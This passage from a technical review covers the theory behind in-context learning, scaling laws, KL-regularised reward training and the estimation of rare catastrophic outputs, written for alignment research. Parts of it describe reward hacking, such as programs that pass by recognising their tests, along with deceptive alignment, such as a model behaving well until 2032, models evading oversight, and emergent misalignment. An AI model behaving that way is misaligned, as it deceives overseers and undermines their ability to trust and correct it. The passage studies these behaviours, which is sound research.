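where p is the weight that each gives to the other. If β = 0, then p = ½, and two tokens that start at 90° are only about 6° apart at t = 3. If β = 9, p starts at about 1/8,100, and in the same time the angle shrinks by less than a tenth of a degree. Nearby tokens thus merge quickly while distant groups can stay apart for a long time. Geshkovski and colleagues proved for several versions of the model that almost any starting arrangement eventually collapses to a single point. The average cosine between tokens measures how far this has gone. In ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer, they found that tokens did become more alike with depth.

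The theory cannot show whether a cluster stands for the subject or task of a prompt, because it takes the weights as given and training determines what the clusters represent. Complete collapse would erase the differences between words, so a useful model must stop short of it. Most transformers use different weights in each layer and have feedforward blocks that can push tokens apart.

### The inferred task as a variable

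In Lu and colleagues' model, Γ multiplied by the average of yᵢxᵢ is the network's estimate of w. If the examples in a prompt change from y = 2x to y = −2x, the same weights produce the opposite behaviour. The memorizer's version is easier to read, because the probability it assigns to task j is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wⱼ · xᵢ)² / 2ρ),

where ρ is the variance of the noise. Suppose that the known tasks are w = 1 and w = −1 and that ρ = 1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the first task has a probability of 73%. After four such examples it has 98%.

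An ambiguous prompt raises the same problem as the coin and the wall. Suppose one input feature represents the coin and another the wall at the end of the level, and both equal the answer in every example in the prompt. An ideal Bayesian learner weights each feature by how much it mattered in the training tasks. If the coin's coefficient had nine times the variance of the wall's, the learner gives the coin a weight of 0.9 and the wall 0.1, so it follows the coin when they disagree. Theory could thus predict how a network will interpret an unclear instruction, if we know the distribution of its training tasks.

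But w is a rule for turning inputs into answers and does not refer to any outcome. It also lasts only as long as the prompt. Anything that persists from one prompt to the next, such as the default for ambiguous cases, must be stored in the weights. In this model that means Γ, which reflects the inputs and tasks seen in training and contains no preference about the world. Researchers looking for an agent's standing goals would therefore need a theory of both the inferred task and the agent's counterpart of Γ.

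### Is there an optimizer inside?

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that trained transformers carry out gradient descent within a single pass through the network. Alignment researchers call an optimizer inside a trained network a mesa-optimizer, and have worried that it might optimize for something other than the training loss.

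One gradient step from w = 0, with learning rate γ, on the average of ½(yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² over the examples in the prompt gives w = (γ/ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ. A linear attention layer computes the same w if Γ is γ times the identity. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that the best linear transformer block approximates one gradient step from a learned starting point. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found that softmax attention models with several heads also closely imitated a gradient-descent predictor.

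However, we can describe the same calculation more plainly by saying that the network averages some products and multiplies the result by a stored table. The two descriptions are identical for a single step, so we cannot determine which is right by matching outputs.

Changing the inputs is more informative. Suppose a network is trained on one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, so Γ = 1, and then receives a prompt whose inputs have variance 4. The average of yᵢxᵢ is now 4w, so the answer is four times too large. A procedure that checked its fit to the examples would detect and correct the error. This network has no such check, and repeating the same step would make the error worse. Lu and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work that also found that linear transformers perform poorly when the input distribution changes.

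A deeper network could take several steps and might adjust them, so the linear case does not establish which algorithm large models use. Lu and colleagues report that there is no clear consensus on which algorithm full transformers use, even for linear regression. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* describes each head as performing kernel regression on the examples in the prompt. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) combines the two accounts, proposing that transformers may classify by gradient descent with a kernel.

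A learned formula for regression is enough to explain the solvable models, and is a simpler explanation than a learned optimizer. Even if a transformer did run a full optimizer on such tasks, it would minimise the error on the examples in its prompt, which is close to what training rewarded. Evidence for this kind of optimizer would therefore not be evidence that a network pursues an objective of its own.

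### Distance from deployed systems

Deployed language models have dozens of layers of softmax attention and feedforward blocks and are trained on text. The solvable models have only one or two attention layers, and most use Gaussian inputs. Cui and colleagues use a single head and fix the value matrix to the identity. Reddy warns that larger models may perform in-context learning by other mechanisms.

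Several predictions still hold in small softmax transformers, including the transition near k = d and the contrast between one drop in loss and several. Applying them to a language model is harder because nobody can count the distinct tasks in a body of text or say how many dimensions they span. Chan and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned a large language model on collections of prompts and found both in-context and in-weight behaviour much like that of their simple model.

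None of these models includes reinforcement learning. An agent's actions change what it sees next, whereas an answer in regression has no effect on the next input. After inferring that its task is to fetch the coin, an agent still has to predict where each move will lead. A solvable model of an objective would need to include an inferred task, a prediction of consequences and a rule for choosing actions based on both, but these models include only the inferred task.

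## Theories of scaling laws, and what average loss leaves out

Nobody can solve the training of a deployed language model exactly, but its average loss follows simple scaling laws, which developers use to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. Theorists have proposed several explanations for these laws, one of which predicts a scaling exponent from statistics of the text. All of these explanations describe only the average loss, which can hide rare behaviour and sudden changes in particular abilities.

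### The empirical law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, dataset size and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Within a wide range, the network's width and depth hardly mattered. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that is still in common use:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

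N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. The loss is again −ln of the probability of the correct token, measured in nats.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, a = 0.347 and b = 0.367. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 1.97 nats. Using ten times as many weights and tokens would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to 1.89 nats.

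The formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between N and D. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward training about 29 times as many weights on only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both roughly tenfold. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to either rule with the same two-layer transformers, depending on whether they counted the weights that turn tokens into vectors.

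They also found that leaving out E can make an exponent look less than half its actual size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

### A sum with a long tail

The simplest explanation takes one line of calculus. Suppose that a task has many components, that the k-th contributes k^−(1+α) to the loss until the model learns it, and that a model of size N learns the first N. The remaining loss is

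Σ k^−(1+α) over all k > N ≈ ∫ k^−(1+α) dk from N to ∞ = N^−α/α.

With α = 0.1, increasing model size tenfold leaves 79% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss requires a model 1,024 times as large. With α = 0.35, a tenfold increase leaves 45%, and halving the loss requires a model about 7 times as large.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes the components to be discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If each quantum needs a fixed number of examples, D examples are enough to learn roughly D^(1/(1+α)) quanta, and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.1, that is about D^(−0.091).

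Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a dataset of 500 parity tasks whose frequencies follow a power law, and the networks followed the predicted curves. For real language models, they grouped tokens into skills automatically and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies matched the measured exponent of 0.083. But that exponent came from a fit without E. When Barkeshli and colleagues added E to a fit of the same family of models, the exponent nearly doubled, which weakens the agreement.

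According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the scaling exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to the case where developers run out of text. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

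### Other sources of a power law

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives a scaling exponent from the geometry of the data. Photographs have many pixels but may vary in only d independent ways, in which case they lie on a d-dimensional surface called the data manifold. A model with N weights can divide this manifold into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the model approximates the correct answer linearly within each region, its error is proportional to the width squared, so its squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.1 would therefore require a 40-dimensional manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) had already proposed the same exponent.

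Teacher-student experiments agree with this prediction, but the relation is less clear for standard image datasets. Merging image classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed it. The manifold theory explains this difference, because merging classes doesn't alter the manifold and the other two changes do. The theory is harder to apply to language. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

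Bahri and colleagues also describe a simpler regime, where either the model or the dataset stays fixed while the other becomes very large. The gap between the loss and its limit then shrinks in proportion to one over the dataset size or one over the model's width, whichever is growing, regardless of the data. Theorists understand this regime best, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this regime offers little insight into language models, whose size and data grow together.

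In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute the power law to overlap between a language model's internal vectors. A model represents more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with vectors that have at most a few thousand entries, so the vectors have to overlap (superposition). When many unit vectors share m dimensions, their inner products are typically about 1/√m. The loss from overlap scales with the square of the inner products, about 1/m, so it halves when the model's width, m, doubles. Unlike the theory of quanta, this explanation works for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, including some that do not follow a power law.

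Across four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues found that loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. In Hoffmann's models, the number of weights grew as about the 2.5th power of width, so an exponent of 0.35 in the number of weights corresponds to 0.88 in width. But the layers that process the text also contribute to the loss, and the measured exponents match the prediction only if that contribution falls at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues do not derive that rate, so they cannot predict the exponent for the total number of weights.

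Kernel theory also yields scaling laws for lazy networks, but *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) confirms that networks that learn features improve faster than a model with fixed features predicts. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore let the features change. If the lazy loss falls with training time t as t^−s, the rich loss falls as

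t^−2s/(1+s) when s is below 1,

and at the same rate as the lazy loss when s is above 1. A small s means that much of the target lies in the initial kernel's slow modes. For s = 0.2, a hundred times as much training leaves 40% of the reducible loss in the lazy regime and 22% in the rich one.

In this model, feature learning does not change the exponent for model size. Bordelon and colleagues found support for the predictions in experiments with nonlinear networks, including convolutional networks trained on images. The calculation takes the kernel's spectrum as an input, so it explains how training alters an exponent but not why real data has that spectrum.

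### Predicting an exponent in advance

Simon and colleagues regard quantitative prediction of exponents from first principles as a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to passing it, for the case where only the amount of text limits the model. Their argument has three steps:

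1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^−1/2. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
2. The next token becomes easier to predict as the visible context grows. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^−γ.
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, the reducible loss falls as P^−γ/(2β).

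Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles:

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and cuts the reducible loss by 20%. The measured learning curves were consistent with both predictions, with no parameters adjusted to fit the curves. The curves for different context lengths also collapsed onto a single curve when rescaled with γ and β, which is a stronger check than matching one slope.

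The prediction depends on training more than the formula suggests, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. They did so because contexts, unlike correlations, are too varied to count directly in the text. Different architectures gave consistent values of γ, which supports their view that it is a property of the text. The tests covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

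The effect of the loss floor, E, is also unresolved. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ by fitting a plain power law to the loss, without subtracting E. Barkeshli and colleagues included E in their fits and obtained a data exponent of about 0.5 for two-layer transformers on educational web text. The two results don't contradict each other, because the datasets and models differ, but a test of γ/(2β) that included E would be more convincing.

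Barkeshli and colleagues also showed that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links, generated random walks along the links, and trained transformers to predict the next point. The loss followed a power law in both model size and amount of data, and an exponential curve fitted much worse. Since a power law could have several causes, observing one is weak evidence for any particular cause, but this result does not refute the theory of quanta.

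They then gradually made the data more like real language. With the same training settings, the exponent for model size fell from 0.98 for text generated from word-pair statistics to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and about 0.5 for real text. With the standard parametrization instead of μP, the exponent for real text was 0.35. If this preliminary difference between parametrizations holds for larger models, no theory based on data alone can predict the exponent for model size.

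### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

In Michaud and colleagues' parity dataset, the network's loss on each task stays flat and then drops, but the drops come at different times, so the average over all 500 tasks falls smoothly. The most common task makes up about 35% of the examples, and the hundredth most common about 0.055%. When a network learns the hundredth most common task, its accuracy on that task can rise from 50% to 100% while its average loss falls by about 0.055% of the starting value.

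The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues compared models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, possibly because each prediction draws on many skills.

Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in ability on published benchmarks are real. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many result from the choice of metric. Suppose a model must produce ten correct tokens to solve a sum, and its accuracy on each token rises with size from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the tokens are independent, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct answers would show a sudden jump even though accuracy per token improved gradually. *An exactly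 solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites related work in which a capability appears abruptly because it depends on the product of several skills that each improve smoothly.

The choice of metric cannot explain every case. The parity networks' loss on a single task also drops abruptly, even though loss gives partial credit. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built internal features before they suddenly mastered the task. The jump in performance was real, but measuring the right internal features could have given warning of it.

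When a model's score on a particular ability jumps, forecasters can check whether the probability of the correct answer jumps too. If that probability rises smoothly, they can extrapolate it. The jump in the score may still matter in practice, because a cyberattack that needs ten successful steps fails if only nine succeed. A metric that exaggerates the change in a model's skill may therefore accurately describe the change in the harm it can do.

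### A behaviour too rare to see

A behaviour that adds 5 nats to the loss on one input in ten million raises the average loss by only 0.0000005 nats. Such a behaviour is ten times rarer than the catastrophic answer in the opening section's example. In Barkeshli and colleagues' refit of Hoffmann's formula, the typical error was about 0.02 nats, more than 40,000 times as large as that increase. Separate curves for each model size fitted better, but their typical error of 0.009 nats was still far too large for them to reveal the behaviour.

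Measuring the average loss more precisely would not help much. If the loss varies by about 2 nats from token to token, a test on 10 million tokens measures the average to within about 0.0006 nats. Reducing that uncertainty to the size of the effect would take 16 trillion tokens. Yet a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce the behaviour about ten times a day. Estimating such rates requires methods that target the rare outputs directly.

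The theory of quanta does include rare skills. With α = 0.1, a skill that helps with one token in ten million is about the 270,000th that a model learns. If researchers knew how many weights each skill requires, they could estimate how large a model must be to learn skills this rare. But the theory ranks skills by how much they reduce the loss, so a harmless fact and a method of attacking a computer can have the same rank.

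Models with the same loss can still differ in ways that matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition may differ in their reasoning and in how well reinforcement learning works on them. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, but many of the behaviours that worry alignment researchers appear only after further training.

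### Scaling fits for safety-relevant behaviour

Researchers can instead measure a safety-relevant behaviour directly and fit a curve to it. For example, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a logarithmic relation between emergent misalignment and training loss in 2026, and researchers have also fitted curves to reward over-optimization. In 2025 Engels and colleagues used games such as debate to rate how well models oversee other models and how well they evade oversight. They fitted both ratings as functions of general capability and used the fits to estimate how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one.

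The slopes in the misalignment and oversight studies are curve fits to measurements of the behaviour itself. Such fits can be useful, as Hoffmann's formula is, but the trend may not continue beyond the measured range. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is 4% at one size, 3% at ten times that size and 2.5% at a hundred times. A curve approaching a floor of 2% passes through all three points. A power law without a floor gives 4%, 3.2% and 2.5%, and a modest test could not detect the difference. At a million times the original size, the first curve predicts 2.0% and the second 1.0%.

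The problem is worse for rare behaviours. If the true rate is one in ten million and researchers test each model on 10,000 prompts, they will almost certainly record zero at every size, so they can't tell whether the rate rises, falls or stays flat as models grow.

A theory would have to calculate the slope without using measurements of the behaviour, as Cagnetta and colleagues calculate an exponent from γ and β. For emergent misalignment, it could use only the fine-tuning data and the original model.

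## Reward training as a Boltzmann distribution

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model. With this penalty, the ideal result of training has an exact formula, so theory can predict the fine-tuned model's behaviour from the original model.

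### The formula

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the model produces output y, and π₀(y) for its probability under the original, or reference, model. Training tries to maximise

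J = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π, π₀), with KL(π, π₀) = E[ln(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Here r is the reward, E averages over the model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures in nats how far the model has moved from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible model is

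π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into J gives

J = β ln Z − β·KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero if π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

This is the Gibbs, or Boltzmann, distribution of the free-energy theories, but over outputs instead of weights. The energy is the negative of the reward, and the temperature is β. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), information theorists were already studying such distributions in the 1960s and 1970s. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

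The model stays the same as the reference at a very high temperature, but at zero temperature, which means no penalty, it puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases in translation, summarisation and code generation where models trained for reward alone became less fluent and less varied.

### An error in the reward

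Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 20 before normalizing. Suppose also that the third score is a measurement error and the response is really worth 0.

| β | First response | Second | Third | KL from reference (nats) | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
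|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.84 | 2.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 4.57 | 2.99 | 0.003 |

As the temperature falls, the measured reward keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then falls. At β = 0.5, the model mostly exploits the error.

*GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, gives the ratio of two outputs' probabilities as their ratio under the reference model multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). If the two outputs are equally likely at first and the reward ranks them wrongly, the worse one becomes more likely. Overestimating an output's reward by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20 at a temperature of β = 1 and by about 403 at β = 0.5, since halving β squares the factor. An output that the reference model cannot produce still has zero probability.

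### Measured over-optimization

Real reward models show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

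With d = √KL, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. In reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of about 7 nats to about 20. Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a hardly changed, so a developer could estimate how far to optimise against a proxy of a given size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

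Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and training then pushes the length past the point where this holds. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score always raises the expected true score, though by less than the proxy score rises.

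The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

Gao and colleagues' curves do not show how the best achievable score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If every response is a candidate for every prompt, a model with a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons can gain at most

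σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2M))).

The KL penalty sets the first limit. If the reward is accurate, the Boltzmann formula reaches this limit exactly, because it raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises this second limit by only about 38%.

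Aouad and colleagues tested the second limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the peak score grew roughly as √(ln M), a fit that explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, including by the Boltzmann formula, rather than training the language model, so their results exclude any effects that training itself might add.

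Both studies use a reward model in place of people, so neither measures the gap between people's labels and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

### When a small penalty buys an enormous reward

A KL penalty limits over-optimization only if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that a model can then have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

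To build such a model, take all the outputs with a reward above t and raise their total probability to c/t. They contribute at least c to the average reward. The cost is roughly

(c/t)·ln(c / (t·P(t))),

where P(t) is their original probability. Suppose c = 10. If P(t) = t⁻³, a heavy tail, the cost is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. If P(t) = exp(−t), the cost stays near 10 nats however large t is. For a heavy tail, the sum Z in the Boltzmann formula is infinite, so no optimum exists at any temperature.

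If the errors are heavy-tailed but the true value of outputs is not, such a model can have an enormous measured reward while being no better than the reference. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. This can fail if the errors are not independent of the true value. For example, if the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors, even if the errors average zero and have light tails.

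Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true value depend on each other, as in the example of answer length. The theorem may matter more for real-world rewards that have heavy tails, such as trading profits.

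### A solvable learner

The Boltzmann formula describes the end of training but not how a network gets there. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solves the learning process for a very simple agent, called the student. In each episode, the student makes T decisions between left and right, each from a new random input x with D entries. Its choice is the sign of w · x, where w is its weight vector. A teacher with weights w* defines the correct choice, which the student never sees. In the basic version, the student receives a reward at the end of the episode only if all T decisions were right.

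After a rewarded episode, each input, multiplied by the choice the student made, is added to w. This is a simplified policy-gradient method, meaning one that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions according to the reward that followed. As D grows, two self-averaging order parameters are enough to describe the student: its overlap with the teacher, R = w · w*/D, and its squared length, Q = w · w/D. The chance of a correct decision is

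P = 1 − arccos(R/√Q)/π,

and R grows at a rate proportional to (1 + R/√Q)·P^(T−1).

With T = 12, an untrained student succeeds in one in 4,096 episodes, so its performance stays flat for a long time. When R/√Q reaches 0.9, it succeeds in 16% of episodes and R grows about 700 times as fast as at the start. The equations closely matched simulations with D = 900.

A penalty for failure shortens the initial plateau because the student also learns from failed episodes. But if the length of w is fixed, a penalty that is too large creates a second stable state with worse performance, and a student that starts at random usually ends up there. Patel and colleagues describe this as a first-order phase transition.

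If the student can earn the reward with only some of its 13 decisions right, it learns faster at first but ends up further from the teacher, because a rewarded episode also reinforces its wrong decisions. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where the agent had to survive a barrage of projectiles. Agents that trained with one life learned more slowly than agents with four, but eventually did better when tested with one life.

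The model leaves out much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult, since the student's actions do not affect what it sees next. Temporal-difference learning trains an agent to predict future reward. It gives each state a value V and adjusts it after every step towards the reward just received plus the value of the next state. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) used statistical physics to calculate typical learning curves when V is a weighted sum of fixed features. The noise from learning on a random sample of episodes makes the error in V level off while it is still significant. Lowering the learning rate over time or adding intermediate rewards can help.

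### Language models trained by policy gradient

Many developers now train language models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives an exact recursion for GRPO when automatic checks supply the rewards. Under mild assumptions, the success probability converges to a fixed value higher than the reference model's.

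*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) follows clusters of similar solutions instead. If cluster k has probability q and a fraction c of its solutions are correct, then under GRPO

dq/dt = h·q·(c − s),

where s is the overall success rate and h is a positive factor shared by all clusters. Clusters that succeed more often than average grow and the others shrink. If two clusters are equally successful, the ratio between them never changes. Suppose a model writes programs that pass their tests in two ways, by solving the problem or by recognising the tests. If both ways always pass and the first starts out three times as common, it stays three times as common.

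These equations assume that training can adjust each output's probability separately, but in a network all outputs share the same weights. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) writes one policy-gradient step as a sum over sampled answers, each weighted by its reward and by a tangent-kernel term that measures its effect on other outputs. A reward for one answer can therefore change the model's behaviour on prompts that never appeared in training.

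The result can also depend on the course of training, which the Boltzmann formula leaves out. Suppose developers train a model to the optimum, reset the reference to that model and train again. The factor exp(r/β) then enters twice, so two rounds at β = 1 should give the same model as one round at β = 0.5. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two procedures gave similar scores on the learned reward, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL, an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it acted much like stopping early. Real training may therefore stop well short of π*, and two models with equal measured reward can differ in quality.

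### What the reward adds, and what it leaves open

Unlike the average loss on text, a reward can refer to an outcome, such as reaching the coin in CoinRun. But a variable in the theory need not correspond to anything inside the network. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) treats the parameters of a reward as external controls, like temperature or field strength in an experiment. A magnet lines up with an external field without containing a model of it. Similarly, the reward in the RL perceptron only determines how the weights change, and the trained student contains no estimate of it. A temporal-difference learner does have such an estimate, V, but on CoinRun's original training levels V could be equally accurate whether it depended on the distance to the coin or to the wall.

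It might seem that we could recover a model's objective by running the formula backwards. Rearranging it gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant.

This works for any model whose outputs the reference model could also produce, including one that answers at random. Every such model is exactly optimal for some reward, so being able to find that reward is not evidence that the network represents or pursues it.

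*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the formula to show that outputs with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so training cannot make one of two equally successful strategies more likely relative to the other.

A trained network might estimate the reward and choose outputs that score well, or it might follow a proxy such as length. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses Korbak and colleagues' result to describe a third possibility, that the network still predicts text, with the reward serving as evidence about which text to expect. Networks of all three kinds could assign the same probabilities to every output on the training prompts and behave differently on a new prompt.

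## Estimating rare outputs from the statistics of wide networks

A model can behave well on every prompt its developers try and still do something disastrous on another. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is trying to calculate from a model's weights how likely this is, using the statistics of wide networks. Its method beats sampling on wide, fairly shallow networks with random weights, but does not yet work on trained ones.

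### What sampling misses

Given a model, a distribution of inputs, and a formal test of whether an output is catastrophic, the task is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

Suppose the true probability p of a catastrophe is one in 100 billion and testers can run the model N = 1 billion times. The chance that they see no catastrophe, and so estimate p as zero, is about exp(−pN), or 99%. If they do see one, their estimate is at least 100 times too high. The root-mean-square error of their estimate is 1/√(pN) times the true value, or 10p, whereas answering zero without running any tests would give an error of only p.

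Such small probabilities matter because they can rise sharply under new conditions. Hilton's example is a model that infers the current year from each input, behaves as intended until 2032, and then does something completely different. This is a simple case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Testers could change the dates in newspaper articles to simulate later years, but an intelligent model might detect other details that don't fit.

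With a method for estimating low probabilities, the testers could randomise the details they can't get right, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the resulting articles would convince the model. Suppose three neurons each check one detail and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. If each fires independently on one input in a thousand, the model misbehaves on one in a billion. Measuring the three separate rates to within about 10% takes 100,000 inputs, while measuring the combined rate directly takes 100 billion. To use the separate rates, the testers must know that the model combines these three neurons and that they fire independently.

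### Passing cumulants through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and averages over its inputs, whereas theories of random networks usually fix the input and average over the weights.

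The algorithm describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])],

which measures skewness when all three are the same variable. Higher orders measure joint variation that the lower ones leave out. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so a short list describes a nearly Gaussian distribution well.

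With a maximum order K, cumulant propagation works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. Multiply by the weights W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ, with one more factor of W for each higher order.
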